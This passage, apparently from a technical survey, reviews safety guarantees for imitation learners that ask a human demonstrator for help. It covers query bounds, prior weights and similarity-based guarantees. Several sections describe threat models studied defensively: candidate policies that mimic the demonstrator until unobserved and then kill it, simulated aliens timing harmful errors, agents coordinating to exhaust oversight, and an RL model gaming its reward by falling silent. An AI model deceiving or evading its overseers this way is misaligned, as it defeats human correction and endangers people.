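Plaut and colleagues proved that too few queries can make catastrophe almost certain, using a problem in which a coin toss decides the safe action in each of a million sections. This result is consistent with Theorem 1. With equal prior weights on all $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible patterns and an α small enough to keep them all in the top set, the imitator would ask once in each section, the first time an input fell there. It would avoid every mistake in 100 million steps by making about a million queries, compared with the 10,000 that were too few. The limit in Theorem 1 would be far larger than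 the actual number of queries because the true pattern's prior weight is so small.

### Other uses of the minimum rule

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) applied the imitator to a problem in training language models. Developers often train a model by reinforcement learning while penalising it for departing too far from a "base policy", a model that predicts human text. The penalty is meant to stop the trained model from doing things that people would not do. But a good Bayesian predictor has to assign some probability to behaviour it has not ruled out, and reinforcement learning can lead the trained model to that behaviour if it earns a high reward.

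They demonstrated this with a language model that played a teacher and earned reward when a simulated student replied in positive terms. The penalty was a fixed budget for the KL divergence from the base model over a whole conversation. With a budget of 20, the teacher learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half of the maximum reward. Even with a budget of 10, it often fell silent. A budget of 10 is enough to make a behaviour certain if the base model gives it a probability of about 1 in 22,000. The researchers doubt that real teachers are silent in that way even that often, which suggests that the base model's estimate was too high. The evidence is indirect because they could not measure how often silence occurs in the base model's training data.

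With the minimum rule as the base policy, this could not happen while the true policy was in the top set. The base policy would never give an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does, so anything within a given budget of the base policy would also be within that budget of the demonstrator. According to the paper, the 2022 imitator is the only agent that asks for help and has been proved to have this property. The trained model would also need to be able to decline to act, because the minimum rule may leave little or no probability on any action. The experiment did not include such a model because the exact algorithm needs too much computation.

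The same caution can apply to predictions of harm. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) consider a system that blocks an agent's action if it might be too dangerous. They compare the system's possible theories of the world to a committee in which one unknown member is right. A majority vote may overlook a danger that only this member sees, but the committee's highest estimate of the danger is never lower than the right member's. They also take into account how plausible each theory is. As in Theorem 2, the guarantee depends on the true theory keeping enough weight as data accumulate.

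*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) uses a similar rule for a group of k existing models, of which at least s are safe. In each round, the algorithm draws an output from a randomly chosen model. It accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models assign to it, divided by the average of all k probabilities. If the algorithm accepts no output in any round, it abstains.

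With s = 1 and a single round, this is the minimum rule, except that it abstains instead of querying. For candidates A and B, it produces the two outputs with probabilities 0.4 and 0.3 and abstains with probability 0.3. A second round would reduce the probability of abstaining to 0.09 and raise the outputs' probabilities to 0.52 and 0.39. If A is the safe model, the second output is 1.3 times as likely after two rounds as it is under A, the same factor as when the imitator asks the demonstrator once.

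## What that guarantee assumes and what it costs

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's theorems require the demonstrator's true policy to be on the imitator's list, and α to be well below that policy's prior weight. The theorems about whole histories also require the environment and the demonstrator to respond to an action the same way regardless of who chose it. The formal model also assumes that the demonstrator answers every query before anything else can happen.

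### A demonstrator missing from the list

A simpler version of the travel-agency example has one client and one question, whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. The client always wants one, but the designers listed only two candidates, which assign yes probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3. Both give a restaurant without a star a probability of at least 1/3, so the imitator on its own recommends such a restaurant for a third of requests. It loses the client after three requests on average.

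A milder mismatch is harder to notice. Suppose the demonstrator answers yes half the time. Each answer doubles or halves the odds between the two candidates, and since neither is right, the odds wander at random. With α = 10⁻¹⁴, one candidate drops out after about 2,200 answers on average. From then on, the imitator's query probability is zero, even though it recommends a star either a third or two thirds of the time rather than half. The query probability therefore no longer measures the error.

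The proof of Theorem 2 fails here because 1/w, the inverse of a candidate's current weight, can rise on average. If the two candidates start with equal weights, 1/w starts at 2 for each. After one answer, it is 3 or 1.5 with equal probability, which averages 2.25.

Cohen and colleagues accept that a computational model will never match a real demonstrator exactly, and that in many settings nobody can satisfy this assumption. They find it plausible that if the best approximation on the list would rarely cause some bad event, the imitator would rarely cause it either, but have not proved this. Such a guarantee would not help the client who always wants a star, because even the better candidate omits the star one time in three.

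Designers can make a mismatch less likely by listing more candidates. *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* points out that the imitator can be bigger than the demonstrator it models, so size need not exclude the true policy. But the prior weights add up to 1, so a longer list leaves less weight for each candidate, and the bounds get worse as the true policy's weight shrinks.

Later research relaxes realizability mostly for environments that restart. Foster and colleagues show that when no candidate matches the demonstrator, a version of behaviour cloning loses at most on the order of

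$$R\,T\left(\frac{\log(M/\delta)}{n}+\varepsilon\right),$$

where ε measures how badly the best of the M candidates fits. In general no better bound holds for it. The horizon T, which their main result avoided, has returned. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the loss can be a tenth of the maximum reward R however many recordings the learner has, and at T = 1,000 the bound is uninformative.

*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) studies whether a learner that has only recordings can limit this growth. According to the paper, results of this kind are hard to compare because papers define error differently, and converting between definitions often reintroduces a dependence on the horizon. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues also work with finite episodes.

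When observations are not independent, Bengio and colleagues still require the true theory to have positive prior weight. They list a version that would need only partial explanations of the data as an open problem. None of these results gives a guarantee for an imitator whose environment never restarts and whose list of policies omits the true one.

### Choosing α without knowing the prior weight

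Cohen and colleagues recommend setting α a few orders of magnitude below the true policy's prior weight, but they give no general advice on estimating that weight. Designers can't calculate it directly because the policy is what they are trying to learn. Suppose each extra bit of program length halves the prior weight, and the designers set α at a thousandth of their estimate. If the true policy's program is ten bits longer than they thought, its weight is 1,024 times smaller than they estimated. The upper bound on the probability that the true policy drops out of the top set is then above 1, so it no longer guarantees anything.

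In a comment on the post, Koen Holtman described what could follow. He imagined ten billion candidates with equal weights. All but the true one are planners with goals of their own, and all predict the world equally well. The demonstrator keeps a hammer nearby to smash the machine at its first odd action, so the planners predict exactly what the demonstrator would do until the demonstrator is distracted, and then they all choose to kill the demonstrator.

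With α = 10⁻⁴, the top set holds only 10,000 candidates. Since the weights are equal, the true policy has about a one in a million chance of being among them. The other candidates agree with each other, so the imitator acts without asking. With α below 10⁻¹⁰, every candidate is in the top set, the true policy disagrees with the rest, and the imitator asks. Holtman accepted that the method works in that case.

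Setting α very low also has a drawback, which Bengio and colleagues measured in a related experiment. An agent chose among the ten arms of a gambling machine that exploded if a payout was too high. A safety filter blocked any arm that was too dangerous according to at least one theory in the top set. Over 10,000 runs at each setting, the filter rarely intervened when α was close to 1, and the machine often exploded. When α was close to 0, the filter blocked almost everything, so the agent was safe but earned little. At intermediate values, the filter did about as well as one that averaged over all the theories. There were 1,024 equally weighted theories, so the theorem guarantees nothing unless α is below about 0.001. An imitator with a similarly cautious setting would hand most steps to its demonstrator.

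### Clients who treat a program differently

Theorems 1 to 3 do not require fairness, but the comparison of whole histories does. Suppose a client stays as long as the demonstrator writes every email, but leaves if they discover that a program wrote one. If fairness held, Theorem 5 would imply that the probability of losing the client this way was zero as long as the true policy stayed in the top set.

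A company could make the comparison fairer by putting the same notice about AI on the demonstrator's emails. The guarantee would then be relative to a person whose clients think they may be dealing with a program, and she might lose some of them too. Clients can also identify the imitator by its response time if it answers in a second and she takes all afternoon.

The demonstrator can also treat the program's actions differently from her own. For example, a sales representative who takes over a conversation might apologise for a sentence the program wrote, but not for the same sentence if she had written it herself. Her policy then depends on who chose the earlier actions, and the proof does not allow for that.

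Vanessa Kosoy, who proved one of the 2019 results on reward-seeking learners with a demonstrator, raised a related problem in the discussion of the post. When a person and a program take the same action, the physical events are different, and a candidate with its own aims might exploit the difference. The candidate might also affect the world through the physical side effects of its computation, without producing any unusual output. The best remedy she knew was homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it. Cohen agreed that the limitation was worth noting.

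### A slow or missing demonstrator

In the formal model, a query takes no time, because the environment produces its next observation only after someone has chosen an action. A real car keeps moving during a query. At 100 km/h, it covers about 140 metres while a remote driver looks at the scene for five seconds. Doing nothing for those five seconds is also an action, and perhaps one the demonstrator would never have taken. A sales agent can usually wait an hour for a response to a query, but not if a client needs an answer before a meeting.

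Designers could add a fallback, such as stopping the car, but they would have to show that the fallback is safe wherever the imitator might need it, and the theorems do not cover this. Kosoy's own proposal, described below, assumes that asking can never turn safe behaviour into unsafe behaviour, and she remarked that people should question this assumption.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, worried that many systems might stop and wait at the same time. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of a sales agent, and each normally asks a question at 1.5% of steps, the rate in the travel agency. Together they average 15 questions per step. If a product recall leaves all the copies unsure, they ask 1,000 questions at once, and one person who answers 20 an hour needs 50 hours to answer them all.

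Cohen and colleagues describe a way to make queries less disruptive, which Hoque and colleagues tested in 2021 in environments that restart. Once the imitator starts asking questions, it continues until its estimated error is well below the level that made it start. The demonstrator answers more questions in total but is interrupted less often.

The agent also needs a demonstrator indefinitely. In their 2024 work on language models, Cohen and colleagues prove that new kinds of events with short descriptions keep occurring, however long an agent has been running. They compare this with self-driving cars, which still encounter unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets. They call the continuing need for human oversight a possibly significant drawback, but find it encouraging that the probability of a query tends to zero.

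In Holtman's example, after the demonstrator dies, every query returns an empty action. The imitator treats these empty actions as evidence and gradually discards every candidate that predicts anything else. It is left with the theory that the demonstrator had always intended to be killed and then do nothing.

### The query bound in numbers

The travel agent has 17 possible actions: doing nothing, or one of 16 combinations of answers. With a uniform prior over the 531,441 candidates and α = 10⁻¹⁴, Theorem 1 limits the expected sum of the cubed query probabilities to

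$$s=17\times10^{42}\times(24\times531{,}441+12)\approx 2\times10^{50}.$$

Each term in the sum is a cubed probability, which is at most 1, so over the simulation's 32,768 steps the sum could not have exceeded 32,768 even if the imitator had asked at every step. The resulting limit on the number of queries, $s^{1/3}t^{2/3}$, is lower than the number of steps only after about 2 × 10⁵⁰ steps, far more than the 4 × 10²⁶ or so that a computer running a billion steps per second since the Big Bang would have completed.

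The imitator made about 487 queries, which a rough calculation predicts much better than the theorem does. Suppose the demonstrator answers yes to a question with probability 2/3, but the probability is 1/3 under a rival candidate. Each answer then doubles the odds in favour of the truth two times out of three, and halves them otherwise. The rival drops out once the odds reach about 10¹⁴ to one, which takes about 140 answers on average. The same answers settle all four questions for a client, so three clients need about 420.

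This estimate grows with the logarithm of 1/α, while the theorem's bound grows with the cube of 1/α. If α were a thousand times smaller, the estimate would rise by about 30 answers per client, but the bound would be a billion times larger. The simulation shows that the bound can be far too pessimistic when the wrong candidates keep making slightly wrong predictions. It doesn't test the bound on harder problems, because no candidate in the travel agency agrees with the demonstrator about a client for 30,000 steps and then departs from her policy.

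Theorem 5 gives a weak guarantee because s is large. To guarantee that the imitator has less than a 1% chance of causing some event during the simulation, the demonstrator's chance would have to be below about one in 10 to the power 10²⁰. A query probability cannot exceed 1, so no action can be more than twice as likely under the imitator as under the demonstrator. That fact alone gives a better bound. Over 32,768 steps, the demonstrator's chance would have to be below about one in 10⁹⁸⁶⁶, which is still useless for ordinary risks.

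Events that the demonstrator would never cause are the exception, because the protection against them does not depend on s.

### The fourth power of the prior weight

The bound contains the factors 1/α³ and 1/w, where w is now the true policy's prior weight. Since α has to be smaller than w, the bound grows at least as fast as 1/w⁴. If α shrinks in proportion to w, each extra bit in the true policy's program halves w and multiplies the bound by 16, so ten extra bits multiply it by about a trillion.

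Cohen and colleagues call this dependence disappointing and argue informally that pre-training would often reduce it. The demonstrator would choose the first N actions, and the weights after those steps would serve as the new prior. If candidates holding about half the total weight get each action wrong, the true policy's weight nearly doubles with each action. In the travel agency, 18 doublings would raise it from 1/531,441 to about one half. The table shows the effect on the bound.

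| | Prior weight | α | Chance that the true policy ever drops out | Value of s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As simulated | 1/531,441 | 10⁻¹⁴ | At most 5 × 10⁻⁹ | 2 × 10⁵⁰ |
| Larger α | 1/531,441 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁹ | At most 0.1% | 3 × 10³⁴ |
| After pre-training | 1/2 | 1/2,000 | At most 0.1% | 8 × 10¹² |
| After pre-training, with more risk | 1/2 | 1/40 | At most 5% | 7 × 10⁷ |

Even the last row is uninformative for a run of 32,768 steps. Pre-training also helps rule out only the candidates that make mistakes early. If one candidate makes a mistake at step 1, another at step 2 and so on, each action by the demonstrator rules out a single candidate, and the true policy's weight barely rises.

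### Candidates that err at different moments

Cohen announced the theorems in February 2021 on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. The debate that followed was largely about candidates of this kind. Some participants worried about candidates with aims of their own. Rohin Shah gave the example of a candidate that simulates an alien civilisation. The aliens realise they are in a simulation and predict the demonstrator accurately so that the candidate gains weight, then make a false prediction when that would benefit them most. Under the minimum rule, the imitator would ask the demonstrator instead of acting on that prediction.

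Christiano wanted to know how many questions this protection would take. He described a case with N equally plausible candidates, one of them correct, and N decisions that could each be catastrophic. On one decision, all the wrong candidates predict the same catastrophic action and only the correct one disagrees. On each of the others, a single wrong candidate disagrees with all the rest. Because every decision has one dissenting candidate, the learner cannot distinguish the case where the dissenter is right from those where it is wrong. It therefore has to ask about all N decisions.

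With 1,000 candidates, that is about 1,000 queries, or 1/w. Cohen agreed that no method could do better in this case and that his own bound was worse, at about 5 × 10²² for α = 10⁻⁶ and two possible actions. Nobody in the debate established where the best possible rate lies between 1/w and 1/w⁴.

Christiano guessed that a correct model of a person would have a weight w below $2^{-10^{14}}$, so a number of queries proportional to 1/w would be hopelessly large. He had hoped the number would grow with the logarithm of 1/w.

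Cohen replied that real data would almost never look like Christiano's case at first. If the first observation were a paragraph of text, at least half of the candidates with more weight than the true policy would probably predict something else. While this continued, the number of queries would grow only logarithmically. Eventually, the remaining rivals might all predict correctly until they had a chance to do harm. The number of queries from then on would depend on the ratio of their total weight to that of the true policy. To Cohen, a number proportional to this ratio did not sound very bad.

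Cohen also expected many harmful candidates to choose the same moment, because some moments offer more influence than others. One answer from the demonstrator would then eliminate all of them. Christiano objected that competent candidates would spread out to avoid moments when the imitator was likely to ask. Cohen answered that spreading out would help harmful candidates in general by tiring the demonstrator, but that each candidate eliminated along the way would gain nothing. Evan Hubinger, one of the researchers who introduced the term "mesa-optimizer", thought such candidates might still manage to coordinate. They did not settle the point, which affects how many questions the imitator asks. If α is low enough, the true policy stays in the top set either way.

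### Kosoy's sketch with fewer queries

Kosoy proposed a different rule for a deterministic demonstrator with two possible actions, 0 and 1. The rule assumes that all harmful candidates together have a prior weight of at most ε, and that the true policy has a prior weight of at least δ. The learner discards every candidate with a prior weight below δ. At each step, it adds up the prior weights of the surviving candidates that predict 0, and does the same for those that predict 1. If one total exceeds the other by more than ε, or if all surviving candidates predict the same action, the learner takes the action with the larger total. Otherwise, it asks the demonstrator.

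A lead of more than ε cannot be the work of the harmful candidates alone, so the harmless ones must favour the same action. Kosoy assumes that following them is safe. When the learner does ask, the two totals are nearly equal, so the answer eliminates about half the remaining weight. After about log₂(1/ε) such answers, the remaining weight is down to about ε. Each further answer removes at least one candidate of weight δ or more, so there are at most about ε/δ of those. The total is of order

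$$\log\frac1\varepsilon+\frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}.$$

For ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.000001, that is about 10 + 1,000 queries. A list with this δ could hold a million candidates, and in Christiano's case the learner would have to ask about each one.

Christiano agreed that the sketch settled the number of queries for deterministic people and a learner that can track all its candidates. For people who act partly at random, he expected the number to be closer to (ε/δ)², which is a million in this example. Cohen was less sure that the argument would extend to the random case, because probabilities can tend to zero and still have an infinite sum.

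### The weight of harmful candidates

The main remaining doubt was about the size of ε/δ. Christiano thought there was a significant chance that the ratio was 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) or more. If a model of a person takes a trillion bits to write down, it would not be surprising if the shortest harmless version were 100 bits longer than the shortest harmful one.

Cohen expected the true policy to be simpler than a harmful candidate, because a harmful candidate has to predict what the demonstrator would do and also determine when to depart from it. Christiano replied that the part that predicts the demonstrator can be longer than the whole candidate, since a short program can generate a long one and then run it. He added that if some harmful candidate were 100 bits shorter than the true policy, padding it with extra bits would give around 2¹⁰⁰ harmful candidates simpler than the true policy.

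Kosoy suggested changing the prior so that such candidates would lose their advantage. Christiano found this frightening because an attacker might exploit any flaw in the new prior.

The theorem is also difficult to apply in practice because it needs every plausible candidate, while neural-network training usually produces one model. Kosoy suggested training several networks from different random starting points. Hubinger expected networks trained in the same way to make similar mistakes, in which case their agreement would mean little. In 2024 Cohen and colleagues thought a group of models might be a step towards a practical version of the imitator, but they were reluctant to rely on one where a catastrophe was possible unless there was a strong argument that it covered all the relevant possibilities.

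Cohen and Hutter later argued in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that even ordinary advanced imitators would probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept extinction if they did. An imitator that took control and let everyone die would therefore be imitating humans very badly.

Cohen and Hutter also replied to a longer version of Christiano's argument, in which beings inside a candidate's simulated world broadcast data that happens to match ours and then insert well-timed errors. To match our data, the beings would have to pick our world at random from all the worlds worth influencing. Cohen and Hutter argue that a candidate could pick from the same collection directly, without the beings, and would be much simpler. If they are right, candidates like Shah's aliens would have little weight compared with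 more direct explanations, which is a reason to expect a smaller ε/δ.

In their reply to Hubinger, Cohen and Hutter consider a network containing an agent that imitates people during training only to protect itself. During that time, the agent's only useful job would be to approve the output of the part of the network that does the imitating. They expect training to replace the agent with something simpler that always approves. They acknowledge that this argument is not conclusive and depends on the network's design.

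These arguments are informal and include no estimate of ε/δ. They also cover only extinction, so an imitator could be safe in Cohen and Hutter's sense and still permanently lose a client.

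## A guarantee based on similarity between situations

The imitator designed by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda asks for help when its candidate policies disagree. An imitator could instead ask for help when it has never seen the demonstrator handle a similar situation. Plaut, Liévano-Karim, Zhu and Russell proved that this can work in environments that never restart, even if some mistakes are irreversible and there are infinitely many states. They first posted the result in February 2025, under the title *Asking for Help Enables Safety Guarantees Without Sacrificing Effectiveness*, and published a revised version in 2026.

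### Earlier guarantees for agents that ask

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) studies a reward-seeking learner that can hand any step to the demonstrator. The environment has finitely many states and actions, and one of N hypotheses about the environment and the demonstrator is true. The demonstrator never takes an action that destroys long-term value, and in every state it has at least a small chance of taking an optimal action. The learner repeatedly picks a hypothesis at random, favouring the plausible ones, and follows the best policy for it for a while. It takes an action itself only if the demonstrator might take the same action under every hypothesis the learner has not yet discarded, and otherwise it delegates.

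The learner approaches the best possible reward even if the demonstrator chooses at random among safe actions. With discount factor γ, the regret is of order $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$ as a fraction of the maximum reward, and the number of delegations is of order $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$. Making the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) 10,000 times longer therefore divides the regret by 10 and multiplies the number of delegations by 10. The regret bound also grows as $N^{3/2}$, so with N = 100 hypotheses it is uninformative until the effective horizon exceeds 10¹² steps, ignoring constants.

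Maillard and colleagues (2019), in *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics*, also assume finitely many states, but their learner gets help from something closer to a local simulator than to a demonstrator. The learner specifies a policy and receives a sample of what would happen if it followed that policy from its current state. In a large class of environments with irreversible mistakes, its regret over T steps is of order √T, and the samples contain only on the order of log T steps in total. For a million steps, those figures are 1,000 and 14, ignoring constants. However, Plaut, Zhu and Russell point out that the bounds depend on how bad an irreversible action can be, and that in the worst case both grow in proportion to T.

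The pessimistic agent of Cohen and Hutter can cope with any environment on a countable list of models, provided that the true environment and the demonstrator's policy are both on the agent's lists and that rewards stay above some positive minimum. Besides the results in the limit described earlier, they proved that the agent respects precedent. If E is an event that has never happened, and the agent's models are rich enough to detect it, the probability that the agent never causes E for the first time by itself is at least

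$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}.$$

Here β is the share of posterior weight that the agent's set of models covers, and w(μ) is the prior weight of the true environment. The proof uses a variant of the true environment in which reward drops to zero forever once E happens, and $c_E$ is the variant's prior weight divided by w(μ). Until E happens, the variant fits the data as well as the true environment does, so the data can't lower its weight relative to the true environment's. While the variant is in the agent's set, the worst-case reward of causing E is zero, so the agent either does something else or defers. If w(μ) = 0.01 and $c_E$ = 0.001, a 99% guarantee requires β to be at least 0.9999999.

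This agent is not an imitator. If the demonstrator tosses a fair coin to choose between a reward of 1 and a reward of ½, the agent ends up choosing the larger reward more than half the time, however large β is.

None of these results gives a finite bound on regret when there are infinitely many states. A learner can ask about every state in a long enough run if there are finitely many, but a driver never sees exactly the same road scene twice.

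### Local generalization

Plaut and colleagues model a state as a list of n numbers, such as the size, density and position of a spot on an X-ray. The demonstrator is deterministic and chooses its action from the current state alone. When the learner makes a query, it sees the demonstrator's action before it acts. The learner is an imitator because it never observes reward and learns only from the demonstrator's answers. The theorem nevertheless measures its success by reward.

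The theorem lets the learner transfer an answer from one state to another by assuming local generalization, the similarity condition from the lower bound on queries. Let $\mu_t(s,a)$ be the probability of avoiding catastrophe at step t if somebody takes action a in state s. Local generalization holds if there is a number L such that, for all states s and s′,

$$\big|\mu_t(s,\pi^d(s))-\mu_t(s,\pi^d(s'))\big|\;\le\;L\,\lVert s-s'\rVert.$$

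The first term is the result of doing what the demonstrator would do in s. The second is the result of doing in s what the demonstrator would do in s′.

Plaut and colleagues illustrate this with two X-rays, one with a 3 mm spot and one with a 3.1 mm spot. If the spots are otherwise alike, the risk of cancer is probably similar, and a doctor's decision about one patient is probably sound for the other. With L = 0.05 per millimetre, using the other patient's advice changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most 0.005. The doctor's decision can still change abruptly at some size, as long as both decisions are almost equally good at that size.

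Now suppose that sending the patient home is safe at 3 mm but adds a risk of 0.2 for any larger spot. A spot of 3.001 mm would require L to be at least 200, a spot of 3.00001 mm would require at least 20,000, and no finite L works for every size. Plaut and colleagues reply that two such X-rays are not really similar, and that a better encoding would reflect this. It could, for example, include an extra number that shows which side of 3 mm the spot is on.

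This reply makes the assumption easier to satisfy but can increase the number of queries. An encoding can always make advice transfer safely by placing states far apart, but then almost every state is unfamiliar and the learner asks for advice almost all the time. Adding numbers to the encoding also increases n, which strongly affects how many queries the learner needs.

### The algorithm

The learner keeps a predictor of the demonstrator's actions and a separate list of states in which it asked because they were unfamiliar, each with the demonstrator's answer. At every step it does the following:

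1. It observes the state and predicts which action the demonstrator would take.
2. It looks through the list for states in which the demonstrator took that same action, and measures the distance to the nearest one.
3. If the distance is greater than a threshold ε, or if there is no such state, it queries the demonstrator, takes the action in the answer, and adds the state and the answer to the list.
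4. Otherwise, it takes the predicted action.
5. With a small fixed probability at each step, it also gets the demonstrator's answer as training data for the predictor. If the state is familiar, it still takes its own predicted action.

Suppose ε is 0.5 mm, the spot measures 3.1 mm and the predictor suggests sending the patient home. If the list contains a patient with a 2.8 mm spot whom the doctor sent home, the learner follows the prediction. If the nearest patient whom the doctor sent home had a 2 mm spot, the learner asks the doctor. It does so even if the list also contains a 3.2 mm spot for which the doctor ordered a biopsy, because that case doesn't support sending the patient home.

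The learner does not need to know L. It also does not need the encoding if it can get the distance to the nearest relevant state some other way. In Heaven or Hell, the list is empty at the first step, so the learner asks.

### Three reductions

The proof starts with a guarantee for ordinary prediction and derives one for irreversible environments through three reductions. Each reduction turns a guarantee for one problem into a guarantee for a harder one.

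Many existing algorithms predict a sequence of actions well if they see the right answer after every step. Plaut and colleagues run such an algorithm only on a random sample of about k steps out of T. If it makes R errors in k steps with full feedback, it makes at most about RT/k errors in all T steps.

R is small if the demonstrator's policy belongs to a known class of limited flexibility and the states are "σ-smooth". The usual measure of flexibility is the VC dimension d, the largest number of states for which the class contains every possible combination of two actions. The class of rules "order a biopsy if the spot is larger than some cutoff" has d = 1, because no cutoff gives a biopsy for a small spot but not for a larger one. States are σ-smooth if no set of states is ever more than 1/σ times as likely as under some fixed baseline distribution. Under these two conditions, R is of order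 d log k + 1/σ.

The distance check limits how much each wrong prediction can add to the risk of catastrophe. The learner acts on a prediction only if the demonstrator took the same action in some state within distance ε, so by local generalization the action adds a risk of at most Lε. If the predictor makes at most M errors in all, the total added risk is at most LεM.

The check itself requires few queries. When the learner asks about an unfamiliar state, either its prediction was wrong, which happens at most M times, or the new state is more than ε from every earlier state on the list with the same action. The second case can happen at most on the order of $1/\varepsilon^n$ times for each action, because a bounded region can't hold more points that far apart.

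**From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward.** The last reduction leaves the algorithm unchanged. The learner never observes payoffs, so they don't affect its behavior, and the bound on added risk applies to every payoff function that satisfies local generalization. In the proof, payoffs can therefore be chosen to represent the probabilities of moving to particular groups of states, with arrival in a worse group treated as the catastrophe. This requires local generalization to hold for the distribution of the next state.

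Plaut and colleagues then use their division of regret into a part due to worse states and a part due to worse actions. With n = 1, T = 1,000,000 and L = 1, and ignoring constants and the factor d log T + 1/σ, the threshold is 0.001 and the predictor makes about 32 errors. Each error changes the distribution of the next state by at most 0.001, so at any later step the learner's chance of being in any given group of states differs from the demonstrator's by at most 0.032. If rewards are between 0 and 1, worse states reduce reward by at most 0.032 per step, or 32,000 in total. Worse actions reduce it by at most 1 per error, or 32 in total, so almost all the loss that the theorem allows comes from the worse states that earlier errors may lead to.

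### The rate in numbers

With the best choice of k and ε, the number of queries and the regret are both of order

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}.$$

Since the exponent is below 1, the share of steps with a query and the average regret per step both tend to zero. The table omits constants and assumes that no two states are more than a distance of 1 apart.

| Dimension n | Threshold ε for a million steps | Queries in a million steps | Steps needed before queries fall to 1% |
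|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 32,000 | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 0.01 | 100,000 | 10¹² |
| 10 | 0.28 | 534,000 | 10⁴⁴ |
| 100 | 0.87 | 934,000 | 10⁴⁰⁴ |

The regret bound has the same rate, so with ten dimensions and a million steps, the bounds allow the learner to query at 53% of steps and still lose 53% of the maximum reward. The omitted factor d log T + 1/σ makes the regret bound about 15 times larger even for the simplest class. Doubling the distance between the farthest states multiplies one term in the query bound by 2ⁿ, or about 1,000 for n = 10.

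The problem is that covering a space of many dimensions takes many examples. The learner may do better in practice if the states it visits fill only a small part of the space, because it has to cover only that part. Plaut and colleagues call the bounds "only barely sublinear" when n is large, and suggest giving the learner an initial set of recordings so that it does not have to fill the whole space with queries.

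Plaut and colleagues report that Ortner and Ryabko found the same exponent in 2012 for environments with infinitely many states where the learner can recover from every mistake. This suggests that irreversibility is not what makes the rate slow.

### What the learner has to know and observe

The theorem requires the learner to see everything relevant to the future. A client who is about to switch suppliers and one who has no such plans may send the same email, but a good sales representative who had spoken to both by phone would answer them differently. Designers could use the whole correspondence as the state, as Cohen, Hutter and Nanda do, but n would then have no limit because the correspondence grows with every message. The state would also still leave out the phone call. Plaut and colleagues describe full observation as a standard but limiting assumption that future work could relax.

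They say the same about the policy class, which the learner has to know in advance. The class also has to contain the demonstrator's policy, and as with the Bayesian imitator, nobody can directly check whether it does. The basic theorem allows only two actions, but designers can handle more by training a separate yes-or-no predictor for each action.

Smoothness is a strong condition that environments with infinitely many states and no randomness generally don't meet. If an action leads to one particular state with certainty, the baseline distribution must give that state a probability of at least σ, and at most 1/σ states can have that probability. The theorem still applies if the policy class has a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure of flexibility that allows for states chosen by an adversary. But this requirement excludes some very simple classes, including a cutoff that can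 take any value between 0 and 1.

Computation is another obstacle. The concrete algorithm starts with a finite list of policies that approximates the whole class, and gives each one a weight. The list typically has on the order of $T^d$ members, or 10⁶⁰ for a million steps and d = 10. Plaut and colleagues accept that the algorithm is not ready for practical use, but note that other researchers have found ways to avoid computing the list explicitly.

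Finally, the learner must measure distances perfectly. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which they call a major open problem. In partial defence, they argue that recognising an unfamiliar state should be easier than constructing a good encoding of all states. But even a small failure rate would matter. In the example with 32 wrong predictions, if most of them occur in unfamiliar states and the detector misses 5% of those states, the learner would make one or two errors with no limit on the harm, and either could be irreversible.

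### How well programs recognise the unfamiliar

Recent experiments suggest that distance in a neural network's internal features is a poor substitute for the distance that the theorem needs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) trained an image classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. A detector based on feature distance rated a dog as stranger than a familiar image only 53.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Training had not required the classifier to tell cats from dogs, so it had not learned the features that distinguish them.

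To find the limit for any detector that uses such features, they trained a second classifier on examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images, which a real detector would not have. Even with features from the largest network they tested, it ranked more than 5% of pairs wrongly on a difficult set of images. Larger networks reduced this error only slowly. Detectors that rely on the classifier's confidence accepted over 60% of unfamiliar images on average when set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

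These results do not carry over directly to an imitator, which has to recognise whether the demonstrator's earlier advice still works, not every new kind of object. A driving program that mistakes a dog for a cat will still brake for it. A detector can flag a situation where the advice still works, or miss one where it doesn't. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) points out that a difference in what a robot observes need not make its policy fail.

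Robotics researchers therefore often try to detect failure itself. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) used only successful runs to train failure detectors for robots that imitate people. Each detector computes a score at every moment and raises an alarm if the score is higher than in successful runs at the same stage. Scores from trained models worked most consistently, and the researchers describe distance-based methods as weaker than the alternatives. In one test, a robot that had learned to clean up spills with white and grey towels was given a green one. It sometimes succeeded, so an alarm for every unfamiliar towel would have interrupted some runs that did not need help.

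Their method's statistical guarantee limits false alarms rather than missed failures. It also relies on earlier successful runs being comparable to the new one, as they would be with restarts. In an environment that never restarts, there may be no comparable runs for setting the alarm threshold.

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), which Plaut co-wrote, tested more directly how a program should decide when to ask for help. In 19 simulated environments, including mazes, video games and robot tasks, a program trained on one set of tasks faced unfamiliar ones and could hand control to a more capable program, with a penalty for doing so. The researchers compared 23 ways of deciding when to ask. No method came first in more than 3 environments, and asking at random did better than more sophisticated methods in several. In 10 of the 19, asking when the program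 had low confidence in its action did significantly better than asking when a detector flagged the input as unfamiliar.

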